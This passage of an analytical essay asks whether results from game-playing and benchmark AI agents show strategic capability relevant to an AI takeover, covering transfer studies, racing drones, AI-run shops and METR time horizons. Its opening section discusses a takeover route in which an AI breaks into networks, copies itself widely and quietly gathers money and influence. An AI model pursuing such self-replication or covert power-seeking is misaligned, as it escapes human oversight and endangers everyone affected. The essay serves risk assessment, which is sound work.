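### A takeover with simple plans

One commenter replied that if elaborate long-term plans don't work, a capable AI would presumably know that too and would choose simple plans in areas where it was strong. For example, it might use its engineering skill to break into computer networks, copy itself onto as many machines as possible, and only then consider what to do next. The later steps in the commenter's example, such as designing molecular machines and recruiting people to build them, are far more speculative.

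Another commenter thought that an AI unable to predict the future might gather money and influence, which are useful for almost any purpose, and wait for an opportunity. This wouldn't have to look suspicious, since ordinary companies do the same. One of the authors asked why an AI would be more likely to succeed at this than ambitious people with AI tools. Barak wrote that an AI no better than people at long-term planning would be "one more deceptive and power-seeking actor" in a world that already has such actors.

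Barak and Edelman can also appeal to the third step of their argument. Breaking into a network is a short task whose result a program can check, so defenders can train AI to find and repair the same flaws. Barak expected both sides to improve and neither to gain a lasting lead. He may be right about software, but the reply requires only one area where attackers gain more from AI than defenders do.

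The simple-plans reply, however, weakens the argument from games, whose first premise is that agents rewarded over short periods have shown long-range strategy. If a takeover requires only a few short steps and some patience, it hardly matters whether OpenAI Five could sacrifice one side of the map for a later advantage. Someone who makes this reply no longer relies on long-range strategy and needs evidence about hacking, persuasion and the defences against them. The test agents that acted on outside computer systems in 2026 are closer to such evidence than any match of Dota 2. If the reply is right, sceptics could also no longer take reassurance from proof that agents trained in games cannot plan for years.

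## Transfer from one game to others and to reasoning tests

Anyone who argues from game results to real-world strategy assumes what researchers call transfer, meaning that competence persists when the game, rules, interface or setting changes. Researchers can measure transfer in software by giving a trained agent a new task in the same game, a similar game, a very different game, or a test that is not a game. The open world differs more from the original game than any of these do. If an ability does not carry over from one game to another, there is little reason to expect it in politics or war.

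### Reusing an algorithm and reusing an agent

DreamerV3, a version of the Dreamer agent that found diamonds in Minecraft, is a good example of a training procedure that works on many tasks. Luo and colleagues report that it handled more than 150 with a single training configuration. RL algorithms often need new settings for each new problem, so this result supports a method claim better than a win at any one game could. But DreamerV3 learns a separate model and policy for each task. The agent that found the diamonds was not trained on the other tasks, so the breadth of the results does not support an agent claim.

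To test an agent claim, researchers keep the trained network and change the game. In a zero-shot test, the agent plays the new game with no further learning. In a fine-tuning test, it first gets some training on the new game. A fine-tuned agent's skill may come entirely from this extra training, so researchers need to compare it with an untrained agent of the same design that gets the same training on the new game. The two tests can give different results, as they did for DQN and its regularised version on altered Atari games.

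### New tasks and new worlds in the same game

A new quest in a familiar game is a fairly small change. Luo and colleagues describe Gamer, an agent that plays through a keyboard and mouse. Its developers trained it first on about 2,400 hours of gameplay, some of it from the role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail, then on about 1,000 hours of annotated play from that game, and finally by RL with rewards that the game environment could verify.

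Gamer was not trained on two of the side quests. Its success rates on the milestones in these quests rose from 34.4 and 47.9 per cent after the first stage of training to 80.0 and 83.6 per cent after the last. The agent claim therefore holds for quests this close to the training tasks. It is less clear how much RL contributed, because Gamer was also trained on the annotated play between the two measurements.

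*MC-EvoBench* (2026) tests whether Minecraft agents can use earlier experience after the world is reset. The rules stay the same, but the agent keeps only a stored record of what happened before. The benchmark compares records from related tasks with unrelated and shuffled ones, because any record might help a little just by containing general information about the game.

Related experience gave no stable benefit. It did not help in either test that involved tools, and a small gain in a test with different species of wood depended on a single run. All the confidence intervals included zero, so the data are compatible with either no benefit or a small one.

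The agents that killed the Ender Dragon made good use of their notes, but they stayed in one world, where recorded coordinates remained correct. In a new world, those coordinates are useless and only general lessons can help. Luo and colleagues describe a similar problem in S3Gym, a set of seven text games. Summaries of earlier play helped when the experience could be reduced to a reusable strategy, but a fuller record could help with tasks that depended on exact details.

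MC-EvoBench is evidence against an agent claim about agents that learn by storing experience. It has little bearing on a method claim about RL, because the agents carried only a record of their experience into the new world, not a newly trained network.

### Related and distant games

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how transfer depends on the distance between games. According to a summary by Luo and colleagues, the team trained existing models further on gameplay data in 120 configurations, varying the amount of data, the diversity of the game worlds and the size of the model. More data improved performance in the worlds it came from. More diverse worlds also improved performance in related worlds, but helped only a little in distant ones.

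Early in training, the models improved across a broad range of worlds, apparently because they were learning the interface. Later, they improved only in the training worlds and related ones. Knowing how to turn the camera with a mouse is useful in many games, but knowing which plants are poisonous in one game may be useless or harmful in the next.

This result counts against the argument that success in games shows an AI could take over. Strategy depends on knowing what other actors want and what one's own resources can do. That seems closer to the game-specific knowledge that did not transfer than to camera control, which did. However, the study measured how game agents transfer to other game worlds and did not test long-range strategy separately.

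*NitroGen* (2026) reports a transfer test with a fair comparison. NitroGen is an agent that sees the screen and outputs gamepad movements. It learned by imitation from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. Its developers left one game out of the training, fine-tuned the agent on that game, and compared it with a network of the same design trained from scratch on that game with the same data and computing budget. On average, the pretrained agent completed 10 per cent more tasks in relative terms, so if the other network completed 50 per cent of the tasks, the pretrained agent would complete 55 per cent. The benefit varied with the type of game and task.

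This result gives the agent claim some support, but training on a thousand games gave NitroGen only a modest head start. Because NitroGen learned by imitation, the result is also weak evidence of what it would have learned through RL.

SIMA 2, an agent from Google DeepMind, follows instructions in three-dimensional worlds. *SIMA 2* (2025) tested it in two environments that were not in its gameplay training, the game ASKA and a set of Minecraft tasks. It did significantly better than its predecessor, SIMA 1, which struggled in both. Its developers thought its initial ability was approaching that of a person playing such a game for the first time.

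This is stronger evidence for an agent claim than NitroGen's head start, because SIMA 2 did not first train on the new games. But SIMA 2 is built on a Gemini language model, whose training data may have included a good deal about Minecraft. That data could have supplied facts such as needing a pickaxe to mine iron, even if the agent had never used the game's controls. The tasks were also much shorter than a whole campaign, so success at them does not establish long-range planning in an unfamiliar game.

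Experience with many games may also help an agent learn a new one faster without making it good at that game immediately. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) tested this with world models, networks that predict what a game will show next. The models were trained on between 2 and 20 games, then adapted to five new games using 1,000 steps of human play.

Before adapting, no model predicted more than 3 per cent of the new games' frames exactly. Afterwards, the model trained on 2 games predicted 26.8 per cent exactly, and the one trained on 20 predicted 35.3 per cent. With similar amounts of data, adding games helped more than adding recordings of the same games. A model trained on two recordings from each of 20 games reached 34.0 per cent, compared with 29.2 per cent for one trained on all the recordings from 4 games. Each model was trained only once, and the researchers had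 looked at the five test games while developing the adaptation method.

Faster learning would help in the open world, where a system gets few attempts. But these models predicted frames and did not choose actions, so someone would still have to show that better predictions lead to better plans.

Skills learned through RL can also transfer between games. Game2Player trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 307 hours of play from 568 adapted web games. According to Luo and colleagues, this raised its average progress on GameWorld, a separate set of browser games, from 30.0 to 53.1 per cent. In *Player-1* (2026), a model of the same size first learned from 6,044 recorded runs and was then trained by RL in sixteen synthetic games. It completed 38.33 per cent of a set of Minecraft tasks, compared with 12.63 per cent for the best rival agent. The rival was a different system, so the gap may have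 causes other than training in the synthetic games.

Both results support the claim that practice in some games can improve play in others. But browser games closely resemble web games, so Game2Player's gain is unsurprising given the 120 configurations.

### Simple games and mathematics tests

Transfer from games to other kinds of tasks would be more surprising than transfer between games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, and a bargaining game called Simple Negotiation. They then gave the models eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, although the game training had included no mathematics problems.

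At every turn, a model wrote out its reasoning, then its move. The only reward was the final result, which was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Before using a result for training, the algorithm adjusted it:

advantage = result − running average for that role in that game

In tic-tac-toe, for example, the first player wins more often, so a win in that role is less informative and earns less credit. Without this correction, the models soon stopped reasoning, and their written thoughts shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

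Liu and colleagues compared self-play with fine-tuning on 25,000 game records from a stronger model. These are the average scores on the eight tests, in per cent:

| Model | Before game training | After imitating a stronger player | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
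| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three models with "Base" in their names had been trained to predict text but had received little or no further training to follow instructions. They gained between 8.0 and 10.5 percentage points from self-play. The other two, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained 2.0 and 1.4 points.

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, used the same three games and Qwen3-4B-Base, but suspected that winning alone might teach a model rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen". They therefore had GPT-4 score the reasoning in a sample of games. One score, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for general methods, such as listing the cases and calculating expected values. The other, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher if the reasoning deepens from turn to turn. Training then used

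modified advantage = game advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

The model's score rose from 10 to 20 per cent on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent on the 2025 problems. Each year's set has 30 problems, so each increase amounts to only three more correct answers. The model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose by about 10 points to 77.93 per cent.

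STRATAGEM is also weaker evidence about self-play than SPIRAL, because GPT-4 rewarded the kind of reasoning that the researchers hoped would transfer. When φ is zero, winning or losing has no direct effect on training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-4's judgments, which draw on more mathematical knowledge than a three-card game provides.

Feng and colleagues also ran SPIRAL's official code. The model they trained with it scored 45 per cent on AMC-23, another set of competition problems, while the untrained base model scored 50 per cent. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6 per cent on the same set. AMC-23 has only 40 problems, so a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 8 points. The drop could easily be chance, but it is still a reason not to rely on gains from any single small test.

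### Strategy or better use of existing knowledge

Self-play may have taught these models strategies that also work in mathematics, or it may have made them better at using mathematics they had already learned from text. Kuhn poker is too small to contain much mathematics, yet training on it alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4 per cent, almost as high as training on all three games.

The base model's low win rates also favour the second explanation. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, it won 17.5 per cent of games at tic-tac-toe and 21.5 per cent at Kuhn poker, while a player choosing at random won 24.5 and 31.3 per cent. A model that does worse than random may be failing to state legal moves or finish its answers, and learning to do so would help it on almost any test. Across six games, a version of the model with ordinary instruction training and no self-play on these games won 57.6 per cent, compared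 with 59.5 per cent for the model trained by self-play on all three training games.

However, learning to produce a legal answer explains at most part of the improvement on the reasoning tests. Models trained against random opponents did not improve on these tests. Models trained against a fixed Gemini opponent improved less than those trained by self-play, even though their win rate against it rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent. The changing opponent in self-play therefore contributed to the improvement beyond the effect of practice with the format.

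Liu and colleagues also looked for patterns of reasoning that appeared in both games and mathematics. Late in training, the models went through cases one by one in 72 per cent of the game records examined and 71 per cent of the mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78 per cent of the game records and 28 per cent of the mathematics solutions. These frequencies are consistent with the models carrying patterns over from the games. But their training text probably already contained case-by-case arguments, and self-play may just have made the models use such arguments more often.

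In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks and, as controls, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems, all with the same optimisation recipe. The three copies and the original model then each answered three times the same 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning tasks.

| Training | Correct answers |
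|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Programming | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

Training on games added 7.44 points and training on mathematics added 6.25, so most of a gain this size is possible without games. The 1.19-point difference is probably real, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 2.02. But Reasoning Gym includes a category of game problems, and training on games led there as well as in algebra, graphs and abstract puzzles, while training on mathematics led in geometry and cognition. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested competition mathematics and software repair, where the changes were inconclusive.

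Another control would give the original model many attempts at each problem. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Self-play that raises its success rate to 50 per cent has made an existing ability more reliable. The model has more likely learned something new if, after training, it regularly solves problems that the original never solves in thousands of attempts.

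Neither of these controls would show that the new ability was strategic. To test that, researchers could train one copy of a model on games and another on mathematics until they did equally well on reasoning tests, then have both play unfamiliar games against adapting opponents. If the copy trained on games played better, that would be evidence that strategy had transferred. As a further check, a third copy could play the same training games with a coin toss deciding who gets the reward for winning, so that it still practiced but its reward didn't depend on how well it played.

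SPIRAL supports a method claim, that self-play in tiny closed games can make some pretrained models better at tests outside those games. It also supports an agent claim, because the same network played the games and took the tests. The tests consist of questions with definite answers, and the gains may stop once a model makes good use of what it knows. A model that uses its existing knowledge better can still be more dangerous, even if it has learned no new strategy.

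### When the game does not wait

Games often pause while a language model thinks. Turn-based tests such as ARC-AGI-3 have no running clock, whereas OpenAI Five had to act in real time. An agent that plays well in a paused game may therefore fail in the same game at normal speed.

Luo and colleagues report such a comparison on four public benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored well above a small version of Gamer, with 8 billion parameters, when the games were paused, but fell well behind it when they kept running. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score dropped by 34.5 points to 17.6, while Gamer's dropped by only 4.4 points to 29.5.

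In RealtimeBench, described in *The World Won't Wait* (2026), the model's last command stays in force while the model thinks. If that command turned a vehicle left, the vehicle keeps turning. The benchmark distinguishes the model's response time from the age of its action, which is the time between the observation and the action taking effect. The situation can change during that time, so an action that was right for what the model saw can be wrong when it takes effect.

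Luo and colleagues report that GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response on RealtimeBench. OpenAI Five would have chosen more than 140 actions in that time. GPT-6.1 Sol beat a faster decision model in five of the six game types when the games were paused, but when they were running it averaged 1.51 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 13.51 for the faster model.

A model that decides in advance what to do while it thinks can avoid much of this loss. *AutoPILOT* (2026) describes a harness in which a language model writes short control programs, which then act without waiting for its next response. The researchers compared it with another harness, VISTA, on the 170 tasks of GameWorld:

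| Model and harness | Success with the game paused | Success in real time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol in VISTA | 84.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in AutoPILOT | 82.9% | 80.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 lost 25.9 points in VISTA and 4.7 in AutoPILOT. Each model had the same knowledge in both harnesses, so most of the loss in VISTA came from how the models' decisions reached the game. The team that killed the dragon in Minecraft also acted through programs.

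*Realtime-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark despite its name, adds a clock that counts a standard amount of time for each token a model writes. Comparing this with ordinary time should help separate the effect of long reasoning from that of a slow computer or connection.

These experiments limit agent claims based on paused games, because the same model can look strong or nearly helpless depending on the clock and the harness. They are weaker evidence against a method claim, since developers can train faster models or let slow ones write their own controllers. The clock matters more for some steps of a takeover plan than for others. Nineteen seconds would make no difference in a negotiation lasting weeks, but could decide a contest with automated defences on a computer network.

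## Performance in simulation compared with performance in the real world

An agent that leaves a test environment may face a running clock and other conditions for the first time. Researchers can measure how much ability carries over by testing the same kind of system on closed and open versions of a task. Good comparisons of this kind are rare, and the closest examples involve racing drones, vending machines and software.

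### Racing drones

Unlike Go or Dota 2, drone racing is impossible to simulate perfectly. At 100 km/h the airflow is hard to model, the camera image blurs, and the motors slow down as the battery drains. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) nevertheless trained a drone called Swift almost entirely in simulation. It then raced three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates, and won 15 of 25 races.

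Swift learned with PPO, the algorithm also used to train OpenAI Five. At every step, it received a reward for getting closer to the next gate and keeping that gate in view, and a penalty for crashing. Training for 100 million steps, with 100 simulated drones flying at once, took 50 minutes on one workstation.

A policy trained only in the idealised simulator flew poorly on a real drone. The researchers therefore flew the drone around the real track for about 50 seconds while external motion-capture cameras recorded its exact position. From the recordings, they worked out how far the drone's own estimate of its position drifted and how its real accelerations differed from the simulated ones. They added both errors to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

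Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, closed the gap mainly by domain randomisation, which gives every simulated drone slightly different physical properties. The policy then learns to maximise

the average, over simulated drones ξ, of the total reward it earns when flying drone ξ

where ξ stands for one set of properties, such as drag, thrust and motor delay. If the range is wide enough, the real drone is just one more variation. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulated tests, a policy trained with domain randomisation could not finish a lap once the errors became realistic, so the technique does not always work. It may depend on which properties vary and by how much.

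MonoRace varied most of the simulated drone's properties by 40 or 50 per cent in either direction. The resulting drone used one camera and motion sensors, with no motion capture. In April 2025 it won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi against three human world champions. Its best official time for two laps was 16.59 seconds, compared with 19.14 for the fastest human. But none of its three opponents finished their heats against it, and neither drone finished the final, so crashes decided the result as much as speed did.

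The real lap times closely matched the simulated ones, but the crash rates did not, because the simulator left out the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images. Some failures also had causes that nobody had thought to simulate. Hard turns pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, which caused several crashes. A camera cable bent under acceleration and touched other hardware, corrupting between 8 and 75 per cent of the images in ten recorded flights. The drone's software tolerated much of this corruption and completed the course with half its images corrupted. A simulator that accurately predicts an agent's speed may therefore still predict its failure rate poorly.

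Racing drones also crash into each other. Swift did not take its opponents into account, and four of its ten losses came from hitting one. MonoRace finished third in a race between four AI drones after flying into one that it was lapping. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drones against a league of varied opponents, much as DeepMind had trained AlphaStar. In simulation, four copies of a policy trained without other drones had an 85 per cent chance of colliding at the first gate. League training cut the crash rate, averaged over races of different sizes, from 78 to 23 per cent.

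Four policies that learned together came to rely on each other's habits, like drivers who keep to one side of a narrow road. They avoided each other almost perfectly, but when each raced copies of itself, it completed only about 60 per cent of the course on average.

The league-trained policy then flew real drones without further training. It finished all five of its one-against-one races, while the Swiss champion Marvin Schaepper completed 53 per cent of the distance on average. He had finished every time when flying alone. The comparison favours the AI, because motion capture gave it the position and velocity of every drone, while Schaepper had only his camera view.

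A policy can transfer from simulation to the real world even when it was trained without a shaped reward. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) describes drones trained in simulation with a reward for winning races and no separate reward for flying fast. The drones then raced in the real world without retraining.

People can still win when the AI has to rely on its own sensors. In January 2026, the human champion Minchan Kim and an AI-piloted drone from TII Racing were tied at four heats each when the drone clipped a gate in the ninth and could not recover. In Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, a TII researcher says that unfamiliar lighting and turbulence from nearby drones can disrupt the AI. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) credits the same team with the fastest lap of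 the event, at 12.032 seconds.

These races refute the claim that RL works only when the simulator exactly copies the setting, but most of the other differences between closed games and the open world remain. A race has a fixed course and a clear score, and lasts less than half a minute. Every drone had a map of the gates, and the teams could fly the course repeatedly and repair whatever broke. The aerodynamics also did not change in response to what a drone had learned, so 50 seconds of measurements stayed useful for the whole contest, but measurements of how people react to an agent may go out of date as soon as those people notice what it is doing.

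The human engineers also did much of the work. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, observes that most, if not all, real-world successes of RL have needed a team of RL experts. Even on Atari games, small decisions, such as whether losing a life ends the episode, can greatly change an algorithm's score, and popular software packages make that decision differently. A claim about how well an RL method works on drones is therefore partly a claim about what experts can do with the method. An AI that wanted to use RL for its own plans would have to supply that expertise or get it from someone.

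### A simulated shop and a real one

Running a shop tests strategic capability better than racing does, because it takes months and the customers have aims of their own. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The model can write emails, research products and check its stock and bank balance. It instructs a second AI agent to do physical jobs, such as filling the machine and collecting cash. Each action moves the simulated clock forward.

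The model starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. Over five runs, the best model in the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and inventory. The one person who tried the task ended with about $840. But Claude's worst run finished below $500. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders, or got stuck in long exchanges unrelated to selling snacks.

Anthropic and Andon Labs then set up a real shop called Project Vend. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop, which consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the company's chat system, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Under its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, it had to make a profit and would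 go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

In the first phase, the AI model running the shop lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which newer models ran the shop with better tools and revised instructions. The business grew to include machines in New York and London, and losing weeks became rare.

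Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow procedures. Claudius now had to look up prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Adding a second AI agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, as copies of KataGo do.

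The remaining failures mostly involved people and laws that a vending simulation would have no reason to include. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. A staff member also convinced it, without evidence, that a colleague named Mihir had won a vote to become chief executive.

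The two projects used different models, tools and instructions, so their results don't show that these agents make money in simulation and lose it in reality. The real shop was also harder to run than most because its customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed looking for weaknesses, and Anthropic later invited reporters from the Wall Street Journal to do the same. Its supervisors made it easier by stepping in when something went badly wrong, which nobody would do for an agent attempting a takeover.

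Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which led Claudius to treat customers as friends. If so, the mistakes show more about the priorities the model learned in training than about its ability to plan. A more businesslike model with the same planning ability might have done better.

In a second version of Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year, according to figures from February 2026. In *AutoVend* (2026), one agent manages 20 simulated machines with a shared warehouse, in places such as factories and housing estates. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a simple set of restocking rules. Current agents can therefore do badly at closed tasks too, so a low score in an open setting may be due more to the task's difficulty than to its openness.

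*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project led to real AI-run stores and cafes within a year. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager, a starting budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease. Keeping a shop profitable for three years is much harder than opening one, so the shop's results over the lease will be a better test of the AI manager than its opening.

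### Software tasks and freelance projects

The most systematic measurements come from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates an agent's success to the time people needed. In simplified form, the curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls with length, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If b is 1, an agent with a horizon of one hour succeeds at 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. The horizon does not tell us how long an agent can run without supervision.

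| Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | At least 16 hours |

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March it corrected its method, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The figure for GPT-5 predates that correction. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. There are too few long tasks to distinguish between very good agents, so the last row of the table is only a lower bound.

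METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most real work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) therefore rates the longer tasks for "messiness", with one point for each of 16 features. A task gets a point, for example, if a mistake would be irreversible, if the environment changes while the agent works, or if the agent has to find out for itself what it needs to know. Similar features separate the open world from a closed game.

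Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks than the length of the tasks would predict. Each extra point on a 16-point messiness scale went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. But the tasks were fairly tidy, with an average score of 3.2 and none above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Running a takeover would presumably score higher still, so the results don't directly show how well agents would do at it.

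METR has also checked whether automatic scores match the judgment of people who would have to use the work. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests in 38 per cent of cases, but none of it was ready to use as it stood. Much of it lacked documentation or adequate tests. In a larger study from March 2026, maintainers of such projects reviewed code that had passed a popular benchmark's tests and would have rejected roughly half of it. METR cautions that the agents could not revise their work after criticism, as human programmers normally can.

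*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on work further removed from software. It used 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed, including architectural drawings, animated videos and small games. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than eleven hours. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's version. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work for 2.5 per cent of the projects. Those agents are now a year old, so the figure is a poor estimate of what current ones would achieve.

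### Lower performance and slower improvement

This evidence might lead a sceptic to doubt that progress on closed tests tells us much about the open world. The sceptic could mean that agents perform at a lower level in open settings or that they improve more slowly there, and these two claims have very different consequences.

Suppose an agent's time horizon on tidy tasks is ten times its horizon on messy ones, and both double every four months. The messy horizon then always trails by about 13 months, the time it takes to double 3.3 (log₂ 10) times, so closed tests indicate open-world performance about a year ahead. If the messy horizon instead doubles only once a year, then after two years the tidy horizon has grown 64-fold and the messy one only 4-fold. The ratio between them has widened from 10 to 160, and closed tests become steadily more misleading about the open world.

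There is good evidence that systems perform worse in the real world than in simulation. METR's messier tasks, its comparison of tests with human judgment, and the crash rates of real drones all support this, though the size of the gap varies widely. Project Vend also fits, but less clearly, because no simulation measured the same models under the same conditions.

There is much less evidence for slower improvement. When Kwa and colleagues divided METR's tasks into a messier half and a tidier half, they found that agents had improved at similar rates on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. In the larger study of test-passing code, the share that maintainers would accept seemed to rise more slowly than the benchmark score, but the difference was uncertain. This result is the best reason so far to suspect a slower rate, and it concerns only one kind of work.

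Low success rates can't show how quickly agents are improving. In the formula above, with b equal to 1, an agent whose horizon is a fortieth of a project's length succeeds 2.4 per cent of the time. If its horizon doubles, it succeeds 4.8 per cent of the time, which looks like hardly any progress. After two more doublings it reaches 17 per cent, and after another two, 44 per cent. The 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index is therefore compatible with either slow or very fast improvement. Mazeika and colleagues did find that newer agents generally produced better work than older ones, even when clients would have accepted neither.

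Drones have also improved quickly in the real world. Bahnam and colleagues report that the top speed at a series of autonomous races was 0.6 metres per second in 2016, and that their drone reached 28 metres per second in 2025. But the tracks and machines changed, and not all the earlier systems learned by RL, so the increase reflects progress by the whole field and can't be compared with the rate of improvement in a simulator. The two phases of Project Vend don't provide a rate either, because the models, tools and procedures all changed between them.

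How these agents were trained matters as much as their scores when judging what game results show about the open world. The drones' flight controllers learned to fly from scratch by RL in a simulator, so they are direct evidence about what such training can do outside a game, but they have almost no strategic capability. The agents that ran shops and wrote software started from language models, as the Minecraft team did, so their successes are weak evidence about what training on games alone could produce.

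Their failures are equally weak evidence that RL would fail in a shop. Anthropic did not train a model specifically to be a shopkeeper, so Claudius lacked the long practice that Swift had in a simulator its developers had corrected with real data. A closer test would be to train an agent by RL in thousands of simulated shops, with customers who lie, suppliers who go bankrupt and laws that differ from town to town, and then have it run a real shop. If that agent did no better than Claudius, its failure would be much stronger evidence against the method claim than Claudius's was.
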